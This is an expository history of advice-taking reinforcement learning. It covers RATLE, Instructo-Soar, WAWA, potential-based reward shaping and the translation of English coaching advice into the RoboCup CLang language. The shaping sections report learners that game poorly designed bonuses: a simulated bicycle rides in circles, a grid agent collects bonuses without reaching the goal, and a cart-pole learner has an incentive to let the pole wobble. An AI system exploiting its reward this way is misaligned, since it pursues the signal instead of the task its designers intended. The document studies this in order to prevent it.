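| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

The four gains in total reinforcement range from 30% to 52%, and all were significant at the 99% level. Nandivada complains that the paper omits the statistical methods behind the 99% figure. Gustafson calls the same gains minor.

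Both descriptions are defensible, and the table shows why. The slides don't list the scoring, but the averages nearly determine it. If a reward item earns 0.7, a killed enemy earns 0.9 and capture costs 1, then a game that ends in capture should give

total = 0.7 × items + 0.9 × enemies − 1

This reproduces all five totals to within 0.03, so an enemy probably captured the agent in nearly every game, with or without advice. The survival times are consistent with that, since even the best average was 46 steps out of a possible 500. Subtracting about the same penalty from every agent's total makes the relative differences look larger. Before the penalty, the agents with advice earned 17% to 30% more than those without.

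The separate columns are better evidence that the learners used the content of the advice. ElimEnemies nearly tripled the enemies killed, and by the reconstructed scoring, about half of its gain in reward came from those kills. Surrounded gave the longest survival, 41% longer than without advice, but the smallest gain in reward, probably because surviving earned no reward and these agents collected items more slowly per step than any of the others. These differences would be hard to explain if a large network had merely learned better in general.

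Still, the advised networks had extra hidden units, and the table includes no unadvised network of the same size, a control that the earlier KBANN experiments on promoters did include. The table also doesn't show whether the advice only saved time or raised the level the learner eventually reached, because the unadvised learner might have caught up after more than 10,000 games.

### Timing, second advice and bad advice

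In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 games. According to Nandivada, the learners converged to the same level of reinforcement regardless of when the advice arrived. This result most clearly separates the system from KBANN. An observer can wait to see what the learner gets wrong before giving advice and lose little in the end, although the learner collects less reward in the meantime.

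Gustafson was not convinced that advice reduces the training a learner needs, and suspected that the new units and links might increase it, because the learner has to refine them too. The timing result is some evidence against this. If the new units needed much more training, the learners that received them last should have finished behind the others, but they did not.

Nandivada says the main weakness of the 1994 work is that the learner can take only one piece of advice. The 1996 paper addressed this, and its abstract reports that subsequent advice "can result in further gains in reward", but not how large or how frequent the gains were. A second rule is easy to add to this kind of network because the rule's units feed into the same outputs. The network has no separate procedure for handling contradictions. If one rule favours moving east and another favours moving west, both values go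 up and the learner picks the move with the larger total. If two rules recommend the same move for much the same reason, their bonuses add up and the learner overestimates that move's value. In both cases, the weights are corrected only through further experience.

The same abstract describes the method as "more powerful than a naive technique for making use of advice", but again gives no figures and does not describe the naive technique. If that technique was to obey the rule whenever its condition held, the advantage is unsurprising, because such a learner could never improve on a rule that was right in most states and wrong in some. A comparison with a less naive technique would be more informative.

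The published summaries contain little evidence about bad advice. Nandivada describes how Q-learning is supposed to "wash out" poor advice, and Gustafson also reports that the method relies on this, but neither gives a result. All four pieces of advice in the table helped, which shows that the learner could benefit from advice that was probably imperfect in places, but not that it could recover from advice that was wrong. The arithmetic above suggests it would usually recover. The harm done before then depends on how long the advice keeps the learner away from better actions and how dangerous the advised actions are. The harm is small in a game that restarts after each capture.

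### "In a natural manner"

Both abstracts describe the observer as giving advice "in a natural manner", by writing instructions in a simple programming language. Calling this natural seems odd today, but it was natural compared with the alternatives of the time, which were to give the learner thousands of labelled examples, redesign its reward, or set its network's weights by hand. Writing that an enemy is near and west is close to how one player would explain a move to another, and it refers to the game rather than the network.

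An ordinary player could not have written it, though. The adviser has to know that *MULTIACTION* introduces a plan, that a loop takes *WHEN*, *REPEAT* and *UNTIL*, and which words the compiler has definitions for. Any idea that needs another word has to be left out. A person who says "hide behind something" has to realize that this means eight rules. The network's internals are hidden from the adviser, as promised in the National Science Foundation's summary, but the adviser has to learn a small programming language whose vocabulary somebody else chose.

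The experiments did not test whether outsiders could do this, because the researchers supplied the advice themselves, four pieces for one game whose sensors and vocabulary they had also designed. Nobody watched the learner in the way the abstracts describe, because the researchers inserted the advice after a fixed number of games, whatever the learner was doing wrong at the time. Gustafson considers it more practical to give specialised advice while observing flawed behaviour than to assemble near-perfect knowledge in advance, and this seems right. But the results, though a substantial achievement, show the effect of inserting prepared rules into a partly trained network, not of learning with a human coach.

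### Other machines that took instructions

In the 1990s, several groups tried to build programs that would take instruction from people and then learn from experience. The groups divided the work between person and machine differently.

Diana Gordon and Devika Subramanian published the system most similar to the Wisconsin one in 1994. Their advice has the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN ACHIEVE this goal", so the adviser can state a goal without listing the actions needed to reach it. The program uses background knowledge about how actions achieve goals to turn the advice into rules that an agent can execute. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the variants that perform best, then refines the rules. The program does more of the adviser's work than RATLE does, and is closer to Mostow's programs in that respect, but somebody has to supply the background knowledge.

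In the same year, Hava Siegelmann showed how to compile programs written in a general high-level language into recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their outputs back as inputs, as RATLE's memory units do. Her language could express far more than IF-THEN rules and short loops, including arithmetic. But her contribution was mainly the translation, and she did not show that the compiled programs would improve with experience.

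David Noelle and Garrison Cottrell trained a network to follow instructions without a compiler. The network receives an instruction as a sequence of symbols and holds it in its activity while performing the task. Training on many instructions sets the weights, after which a new instruction changes the network's behaviour at once without changing any weight. They were interested partly in how people can follow an instruction immediately and yet improve with practice. To advise a game-player this way, the network would first have to learn from examples what the instructions mean, whereas RATLE's compiler has those meanings built in. But nobody has to work out by hand which units each phrase should create.

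Only one of these systems accepted English. Huffman and Laird (1995), in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, built Instructo-Soar, a program that learns tasks by conversing with an instructor in a simulated world with a robot arm. It runs on Soar, a general architecture that represents a program's knowledge as IF-THEN rules. If the instructor gives a command that Instructo-Soar has not learned, such as to pick up a block, it asks for the next step, and the instructor leads it through the task one simple sentence at a time. A step can itself be an unlearned command, so the instructor can build complicated tasks out of simpler ones.

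Instructo-Soar handles an instruction in nearly the opposite way to RATLE. It tries to explain why the instruction works by simulating the action and checking whether it leads towards the goal. If the simulation succeeds, the program builds a general rule from the features of the situation that mattered to the explanation. From one instruction about a red block, it can work out that the colour is irrelevant, whereas RATLE would discover an irrelevant condition only statistically, over many games. If the explanation fails because the program lacks some knowledge, it can guess what is missing or ask the instructor for more.

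The instructor can also give instructions for situations that have not arisen, as in "if the light is on, do this", or forbid an action. Huffman and Laird wanted the instructor to be able to teach any kind of knowledge the agent needed in any situation, and Instructo-Soar came much closer to this than the Wisconsin system. It accepted instructions in English, though only in simple sentences about a small world.

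The instructed program had no reward to learn from, so if the instructor or its own model of the world was wrong, it had no scores with which to correct the resulting rule. It also needed a world it could simulate, with distinct objects and predictable actions. An enemy that moves unpredictably would make its explanations hard to complete. Its input was more natural than the Q-learner's, which had to be written in a programming language, but the Q-learner could refine its advice by trial and error. Nobody in this group of researchers combined the more natural input with refinement by trial and error.

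### From a grid to the web

The most practical descendant of RATLE was the Wisconsin Adaptive Web Assistant (WAWA), which Tina Eliassi-Rad developed with Shavlik. *A System for Building Intelligent Agents that Learn to Retrieve and Extract Information* (Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik, 2002) describes WAWA as a quick and easy way to build software agents that a user can instruct and that then adapt themselves. Its retrieval agents look for pages the user would want, and its extraction agents pick particular facts out of documents, such as the speaker and time in a seminar announcement.

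Users write their interests in a language for describing the contents and structure of web pages, and a compiler turns them into knowledge-based neural networks. For retrieval, one network scores pages to determine which the agent shows, and another scores links to determine which it follows next. The advice can be useful before the user has rated anything. Shavlik had made the same argument for rules about genes, but it is stronger here because few users have the patience to supply examples.

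The agent can then refine its scores using page ratings from users and training examples it creates itself, as in reinforcement learning. When it follows a link, it scores the page it reaches and uses that result to correct the score it had given the link, so no user has to label the link. These examples are only as good as the page scores. If the advice about pages is wrong, the agent will learn to follow links to the wrong pages until a user's ratings correct it. RATLE did not have this problem, because its reward came from the game itself.

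The main test for retrieval was an agent that finds people's home pages. In a 1998 study, it was more effective than the home-page finder of a leading commercial search site. Unlike the video game, this task allowed a comparison with a real product, but it suits hand-written rules unusually well because home pages have telltale features, such as a person's name in the title, that a researcher who knows the web can list. The commercial service also had to serve everybody and could not learn from one person's instructions. The doctoral thesis on the system, *Building Intelligent Agents that Learn to Retrieve and Extract Information* (Eliassi-Rad, 2001), treats retrieval and extraction as two uses of the same design. The experiments on seminar announcements tested extraction.

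WAWA gave the user a larger role. Web searchers know better than any researcher what they want to find, and some of their instructions express preferences rather than claims about where reward lies. But searchers still had to write their instructions in a formal language with a vocabulary suited to web pages, since the grid game's vocabulary was of no use here. Each new task needed new terms, and somebody had to connect them to the network's inputs.

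## Advice as extra reward or starting values, 1999 to 2003

RATLE's compiler had to add units to the learner's neural network. A simpler method, called reward shaping after a term from experimental psychology, leaves the learner as it is and gives it extra reward for doing what the adviser recommends. This works with any reinforcement learner, since they all already accept a reward. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes how B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it, because a rat left to itself might take far too long to find the lever. In the 1990s Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti similarly trained a real robot by translating an expert's instructions into rewards while it worked.

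### A bicycle that went in circles

The learner may find a way to collect the bonus without doing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The learner rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

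In University of Toronto course slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of four squares with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the step onto the goal gives an additional 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. Going straight from the first square to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. Each detour on the way adds 1, so a learner that does not discount later rewards can always increase its total by making another.

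"Ride towards the goal" is good advice, but it was translated badly into reward. One way to correct this is to subtract as much reward for moving away as the bonus adds for moving closer. In Klassen's row, a step forward then still earns 2, but a step back loses 4, so the detour loses 2 in total, as it did before the bonus was added.

### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the environment's reward plus the shaping reward

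F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. Their theorem states that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

The reason is that nearly everything cancels. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does. Every policy's total reward from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the optimal policy remains optimal. Klassen adds that a nearly optimal policy for the altered task is therefore also nearly optimal for the original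 one.

If γ = 0.9 and squares A and B have potentials of 0 and 10, stepping from A to B earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Stepping back earns 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing. Starting from B, the same trip earns −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, but so does standing still on B for two steps. With negative potentials, a single lap can have a small positive total. These nonzero totals are harmless because the total extra reward over the whole future is the same for every policy.

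The argument needs adjusting when episodes end, because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks to zero. The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the agent in Maclin and Shavlik's video game, for example, could gain by letting an enemy capture it in a promising position. When γ is 1, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state from which it can earn no more reward.

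Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the task works, only shaping rewards of this form are safe, because any other form changes the best policy in some task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve a task's optimal policies.

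### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, so the advice is entirely in the choice of Φ. One of the 1999 experiments used a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random one otherwise. As Klassen explains, an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so a reasonable estimate of a state's value is

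Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. A step closer raises the potential by 1.25, so together with the cost of the step the learner receives 0.25. A step away gives it −2.25. Without shaping it receives −1 in both cases and learns nothing about direction until it has reached the goal. An average attempt to move closer earns 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 in shaping, which just cancels the cost.

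In a second experiment, the learner had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal by the direct route. Each flag collected raises the potential by a fifth of t. This is close to ordinary advice, since it breaks the task into stages and leaves the learner to work out how to complete each one.

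The ideal potential is the state's true value under the best policy. In the six-square world from the beginning of this history, the top left square is worth 90 and the top middle square 100. With these values as potentials, moving from left to middle earns 0.9 × 100 − 90 = 0, and moving from the middle onto the goal earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. Moving back from middle to left earns 0.9 × 90 − 100 = −19. Every good step earns 0 and every bad step brings an immediate loss, so the learner no longer has to look ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need a learner, so in practice the aim is to estimate them roughly.

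### The same effect from better starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that when Q-values are stored in a table, this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values. Suppose one Q-learner starts with some table of Q-values and receives the shaping reward. A second receives no shaping reward but starts with the same table, with Φ(s) added to each value for state s. If both go through the same experiences, each update changes both tables by the same amount.

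Suppose the top left square has a potential of 40 and the top middle one a potential of 60, and two learners each step from left to middle and get no reward from the environment. The first learner starts with all its Q-values at zero. Its shaping reward is 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 14, so its error is 14, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises its Q-value for that step to 7. The second learner starts with a Q-value of 40 for the step and 60 for each action in the next square. Its error is 0.9 × 60 − 40, also 14, and its Q-value rises to 47. The two Q-values still differ by 40, and the same calculation applies to every later update.

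The two learners also behave alike, because the second learner's values in a given square are all higher by the same amount, and the usual ways of choosing actions, including both exploration methods described earlier, depend only on the differences between values. The reward and the starting values, two of the four places where advice can enter a learner, are therefore equivalent here. For tasks with a table, Wiewiora recommends the simpler method of filling in the starting values and leaving the reward alone.

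A potential sets the learner's starting Q-values, so it can slow learning down even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a task where the learner has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The first action the learner tries then looks better than the untried ones, so the learner keeps repeating it. If the starting values are too high, an action's value drops after the learner tries it, and the learner moves on to another. In a deterministic environment, it then needs only polynomial time to reach the goal.

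Even adding the same number to every potential except the goal's affects learning. With γ at 0.9, raising Φ by 10 in those states adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to the reward for every step that doesn't reach the goal. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the learner starts out more optimistic and explores more.

### Advice about actions

A potential over states cannot directly express "if an opponent is close, pass". It raises or lowers all the actions in a state together, whereas the advice favours one of them. In 2003 Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method to potentials over pairs of states and actions. In the first of their two versions, look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

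F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the learner takes next.

Brys and Taylor point out in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, a set of tutorial slides, that the natural way to write the rule about passing would penalize a player for following it. The rule would give the advised action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. If a player passes as advised and no rule applies to its next action, the shaping reward for the pass is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The dribble that brought the player into position to pass earns 0.9.

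This happens because the shaping rewards from a given choice onwards now cancel to leave −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state. The advised action loses 1 and the other actions lose nothing, so the ranking can change. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan corrected this by having the learner take the action with the largest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a) instead of the largest Q(s, a).

Suppose passing has a true value of 6 and holding the ball 5, either action ends the episode, and the advice gives passing a potential of 2. With shaping, the learner's Q-values approach 6 − 2 = 4 for passing and 5 for holding. If it chose by Q-value alone, it would hold the ball, even though the advice was correct. If it adds the potential back before choosing, it compares 6 with 5 and passes.

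The addition also makes the advice useful from the first step. Before any experience, both Q-values are 0, so the sums are 2 for passing and 0 for holding, and the player passes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-value for passing rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3, so its sum rises from 2 to 4 and then to 5. An ordinary learner that started with a value of 2 for passing would have the same sums, because the penalty only cancels the starting bonus as experience replaces it.

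Bad advice also wears off. If passing is worth only 3, its sum settles at 3, and the player keeps passing until it has held the ball twice while exploring. Those attempts raise the value of holding from 0 to 2.5 and then to 3.75, so the player then prefers to hold.

RATLE did something similar when its compiler connected a rule to an action with a heavily weighted link. The link's weight acted as a bonus that training could change, whereas here the bonus stays fixed and the Q-values adjust around it. The soccer learners of 2004 also used a fixed bonus, in a component called the advice unit.

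The second version, look-back advice, compares the present action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action) / γ

Now a pass that follows the advice earns the learner an extra reward of 1 at once, provided the previous action had no potential. If the next action has no potential, the learner loses 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which counts as 1 after discounting. The total discounted extra reward from any choice onwards depends only on the learner's previous action, which it can no longer change, so it can choose by Q-value alone.

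The drawback is that the reward for an action also depends on the previous action. The same pass in the same position can earn 1 or −0.11, so a table with one entry for that pass can store only an average. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, the 2003 work provided the theory only for look-ahead advice.

### Can any bonus become a potential?

An adviser who wants to encourage an action would still rather specify a bonus than work out a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who recommends the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice gives the learner no encouragement for that step. To prevent this, the expert would have to know how the states connect, which is part of what the learner is supposed to find out.

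Their solution was to let the adviser write any advice reward R† and have the learner compute a suitable potential. Beside its Q-values, the learner keeps a second table (or formula) Φ, which it trains in the same way but on the negative of the advice reward. Once Φ is accurate,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average

and rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side is look-ahead advice, and the right side is the bonus that the adviser asked for. The potential changes while the learner trains, but Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had argued in 2012 that shaping with changing potentials over states keeps its guarantee. Harutyunyan and colleagues extended the argument to actions.

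They first tried it on a miniature version of the bicycle problem, a 20 × 20 grid with a bonus for every move right or down, towards the goal in the far corner. A learner that received the bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes as it learned to collect the bonus without reaching the goal. A learner that used the computed potential improved much faster than one without advice.

The second test was cart-pole, in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 45 degrees or has stayed up for 10,000 steps. The advice was to push in the direction in which the pole leans. The researchers themselves translated this advice into a function that equals 0.1 when the push matches the lean and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of training, over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

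| Form of the advice | Each learner's best γ | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Bonus added directly to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Bonus used as a look-ahead potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential computed from the bonus | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The direct bonus worked well here because a learner that repeats a loop of actions to collect bonuses also keeps the pole up, which is the whole task. But a perfectly upright pole would earn no bonus, so this learner has an incentive to let it wobble.

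The 80 steps in the third row look like the same problem as the penalised pass. A learner that always follows the advice loses 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02 per step, or 0.1 in total after discounting. If the penalty for a fall is 1, a fall twenty steps ahead counts for only 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, which is less than the penalty for following the advice. With γ at 0.99, the same fall counts for about 0.82. Adding the potential back when the learner chooses an action would remove the problem for a tabular learner, but Harutyunyan and colleagues describe this variant only as the one "closest" to look-ahead advice and do not mention that step for it.

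### The flaw in the argument

The computed potential did best in both columns, but Paniz Behboudian and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed in 2020 that the guarantee behind it was wrong. Suppose, for example, that a player can pass, which is worth 1, or shoot, which is worth 0, and the episode ends either way. Bad advice gives a bonus of 2 for shooting. The learned potential of shooting goes to −2, so the shaping reward for a shot becomes 0 − (−2) = 2. The Q-value of shooting then settles at 2 and that of passing at 1, so the player always shoots. Adding the bonus directly to the reward would have had the same result.

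Harutyunyan and colleagues made the mistake of summing the shaping rewards from the start of learning. That sum is −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential's starting value, and because they set Φ₀ to zero, it seemed to need no correction. But a choice made at a later time t affects only the rewards from then on, which sum to −Φₜ(s, a). By then the potential reflects the advice and differs from action to action.

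The 2015 paper already contained the contradiction. It proved that the shaping reward equals R† on average, and a learner given R† on average has the same best policy as one given R† directly. The grid experiment does not establish the claim, because it used sensible advice and lasted only 100 episodes. Behboudian and colleagues also tested unhelpful advice, and the method failed with it.

The learner can restore the guarantee by choosing actions according to Q + Φₜ, where Φₜ is the current potential. In the example, this gives 2 − 2 = 0 for shooting and 1 for passing. But it also removes the benefit of good advice, because adding the potential when choosing cancels what the shaping reward added to the Q-value.

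Behboudian and colleagues therefore took the advice out of the reward and applied it to the policy instead. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, the learner updates its Q-values from the environment's reward alone. It learns the value of the advice in a separate table and adds a share of that value to the Q-values when choosing actions. The share falls to zero over time, leaving only the Q-values. Somebody has to set the rate of this decline, since lowering the share too quickly wastes good advice and lowering it too slowly prolongs the effect of bad advice.

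More recent theory extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, but only for tasks with episodes that end, and only if the potential satisfies an extra condition at the boundary. This does not restore the 2015 claim in its original form.

### Speed, approximation and goals

Even where the 1999 theorem holds, it covers only which policies are best, not how soon a learner finds one. A potential that rises in the wrong direction can keep the learner away from the goal for a very long time. Brys and Taylor also complain of a "hidden tuning problem". In most papers, the researchers adjust the potential and its scale many times beforehand, and the learning curves leave out the experience used for this tuning. One remedy they describe is to train with several potentials at different scales and combine the results.

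The gains may also be smaller in harder tasks. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but it was less sensitive to how the researchers scaled it. This is useful because tuning rewards takes up much of the work in robotics.

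Function approximators weaken the guarantee further. The optimal policy of the task stays the same, but a limited formula may be unable to represent the shifted values. Suppose the formula gives two states the same values, although one has a potential of 0 and the other a potential of 10. If the learner has mostly tried passing in the first and holding in the second, its estimate for passing drops by about 1 and its estimate for holding by about 9. Passing then looks about 8 points better relative to holding, only because of where each action was tried. In a table, each state would have its own entry, and the shift would cancel when the two actions were compared.

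An approximator can also make shaping more useful. Wiewiora notes that the potential can be any function of the full state, so it can use information that the learner's features leave out. Starting values are also harder to set without a table. The equivalence proof doesn't show which effect will be larger, and Wiewiora left the question open.

Potential-based shaping does not suit advice about goals, such as "don't foul anyone", because it is guaranteed not to change which policy is best. Adding a plain penalty for each foul to the reward can change the best policy, which is what the coach wants here. The same choice between a potential and a plain reward term arises with the reward code that language models now write.

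## Translating English into the RoboCup coach language, 2003 to 2009

Somebody first had to write advice as a program or a formula, whether it ended up in network weights, starting values or extra reward. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, set out to remove that step by letting ordinary users advise a learner in English as it practised simulated soccer. Raymond Mooney's group at the University of Texas at Austin led the half of the project that translated English into a formal advice language. The other half fed formal advice to a learner in keepaway, a small game of keeping the ball from opponents. Jude Shavlik, who had built RATLE with Maclin, took part from Wisconsin.

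This time nobody had to design an advice language, because the soccer simulator already had one.

### Coaching simulated players

RoboCup is an international research initiative built around robot soccer. Its simulator league uses no physical robots. A server program models the movements of the ball and the players, and each player is a separate program that connects to the server. A player receives noisy distances and angles to the objects it can see every 150 milliseconds, and it can turn, dash or kick every 100 milliseconds.

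In the league's coach competition, a separate program, the coach, advised the team. Kuhlmann and Stone explain the rules in their slides, *Coaching a Learning Soccer Agent in the RoboCup Simulator*. The coach saw the whole field without noise and could study recordings of the opponent beforehand. But it could send a message only once every 300 cycles, or about half a minute, and the message arrived five seconds late, so it could not direct individual kicks. The organisers scored coaches by goal difference.

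In RoboCup coach competitions before 2003, even the best coach's advice made its team play worse than it did with no advice, probably because the players already had a coherent strategy. In 2003 the organisers used a team that combined players from three universities and had little default strategy, and coaching helped. The Texas coach placed first, but the difference between it and the runner-up was not statistically significant.

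The Texas group's tests suggest that sensible-sounding advice doesn't always help. The uncoached team lost to one opponent by an average of 4.1 goals. It won by 2.6 when it used a formation the coach had learned by imitating a successful team, but lost by 5.4 when it followed hand-written rules of general soccer strategy instead. The same rules helped against two other opponents.

### What CLang can express

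The coaches and players came from different institutions, so they needed a common language, CLang. A CLang rule has a condition and one or more directives. The condition describes a situation, such as which player has the ball or which part of the field the ball is in. A directive names some players and an action they should or should not take, such as passing, shooting or moving to a region. Regions can have names, like the midfield or a penalty area, or a coach can define them with coordinates. Mooney (2007) counts 133 grammar rules for building CLang expressions from smaller ones in *Learning for Semantic Parsing*, a review of his group's work.

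Here are two English sentences with their CLang forms. The first is from Kate and Mooney's *Using String-Kernels for Learning Semantic Parsers* (2006), and the second is from Kuhlmann and colleagues.

| English | CLang |
|---|---|
| If the ball is in our goal area then our player 1 should intercept it. | `((bpos (goal-area our)) (do our {1} intercept))` |
| No one pass to the goalie. | `((bowner our {0}) (dont our {0} (pass {1})))` |

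*bpos* means "ball position", *bowner* means "ball owner", and 0 stands for all the players. The second rule literally means "when any of our players has the ball, none of our players should pass to player 1". The English sentence leaves out the condition, the team, and the fact that the goalie is player 1, so a translator has to supply them.

### English written from the formal statements

To learn to translate, a program needs English sentences paired with their CLang forms. The Texas group made these pairs by writing English translations of CLang statements that coaches had sent in the 2003 competition.

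The group's two accounts from 2004 disagree on how many CLang statements were selected. Kuhlmann and colleagues give 500. Kate, Wong and colleagues (2004), in the technical note *Learning Transformation Rules for Semantic Parsing*, describe picking 560 at random and dividing them among four annotators. They then kept only the 300 shortest, because long statements had produced unnatural, confusing English. These were 202 rules, 38 conditions and 60 regions, so about a third of the examples are definitions rather than advice.

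Later papers from the group describe the 300 as randomly selected and give an average sentence length of 22.52 words, compared with 18.77 in the note. Either the selection or the way of counting words changed, and counting punctuation might explain the difference. If the selection stayed the same, the accuracy figures below apply only to the shorter half of what the group had translated.

A more important problem is that the English sentences in the corpus were written from CLang statements, so all of them can be expressed in CLang. Nobody had to work out what a spectator's advice, such as "spread out" or "stop giving it away", means in terms of regions and player numbers.

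The competition's coaches, which were programs, wrote most of the original CLang rules. The Texas coach, for example, learned to predict the opponents' passes and turned each prediction into a defensive rule. One rule places player 4 between opponents 10 and 7 whenever opponent 10's sideways coordinate is greater than 17.7. Kate and colleagues asked the annotators to use natural phrases such as "our half" in place of coordinates where they could. They also added a few expressions to CLang for things that are easy to say in English, such as "all our players except player 4". A program could convert these expressions back into standard CLang.

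The group built its other main corpus in the opposite direction. Undergraduates wrote questions about US geography, and researchers then translated them into a database language. Those questions average 6.87 words, less than a third the length of the soccer sentences. Questions tend to be shorter than instructions, but people who start from their own thoughts probably also write more simply than people paraphrasing code.

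### Four replacements

The simplest translator that Kuhlmann and colleagues describe repeatedly replaces English phrases with labels. Each rule pairs an English pattern with a piece of CLang grammar. Wherever the pattern occurs, the translator replaces the matching words with a label for the kind of CLang expression they produce, and stores the expression under that label. Their example sentence is "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10."

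1. The pattern "player N has the ball" produces a condition, `(bowner our {N})`. With N equal to 2, the sentence becomes "If CONDITION, player 2 should pass to player 10."
2. The pattern "pass to player N" produces an action, `(pass {N})`. The sentence becomes "If CONDITION, player 2 should ACTION."
3. The pattern "player N should ACTION" produces a directive, `(do our {N} ACTION)`, which leaves "If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE."
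4. The pattern "If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE." produces a complete rule.

Expanding the labels gives `((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10})))`. The word "our" isn't in the English sentence, so it comes from the patterns.

Because the fourth pattern uses labels instead of mentioning players or passes, it works for any condition and any directive, however complicated. Each replacement follows a rule of CLang's grammar, so a finished translation is always valid CLang, though it may be the wrong translation.

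But the words have to match. "When player 2 gets the ball, he should look for player 10" means much the same thing but fits none of these four patterns. Kuhlmann and colleagues considered writing more patterns by hand manageable for a domain as restricted as soccer coaching, but very laborious. They preferred to have a program learn the patterns from the corpus.

### How SILT learned its patterns

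For each rule of the CLang grammar, the program SILT (Semantic Interpretation by Learning Transformations) treats the training sentences whose CLang form uses the rule as positive examples and the rest as negative examples. It then looks for a word pattern that occurs in many of the positive examples and few or none of the negative ones.

SILT starts with whole sentences as patterns and generalises them in pairs, keeping the words they share in the same order. In an example from Kate and colleagues, SILT learns how English expresses taking up a position in a region. One sentence contains "position player N at REGION", and another contains "position of player N should be at REGION". The shared words are *position, player, N, at, REGION*. The second sentence has one extra word after "position" and two before "at", so SILT's pattern allows gaps of those sizes.

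Two sentences usually share several such sequences, so SILT scores each one as its length minus 0.4 times the total size of its gaps. The sequence above has five items, counting both words and labels, and its gaps total three, so it scores 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.8. Without "position" it would score 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. The score favors long sequences because they are less likely to match the wrong sentences, and small gaps because the words are then more likely to belong to one phrase. SILT doesn't use English grammar, so it matches "position" in the two sentences even though the word is a verb in one and a noun in the other.

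It learns the smallest expressions first. Once it has patterns for regions, it replaces the matching words in all the training sentences with the label REGION, then learns patterns for actions that contain regions, and so on up to complete rules. Some patterns require a word that they don't replace. For example, a pattern for conditions can require an "If" in front but leave it in the sentence, because the pattern for the whole rule has to match that "If" later.

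This order also causes SILT's main weakness. Applying a slightly wrong pattern at a low level can leave a sentence that no higher pattern fits, and SILT can't undo the match. Even among its training sentences, it translated only 49.3% completely and correctly.

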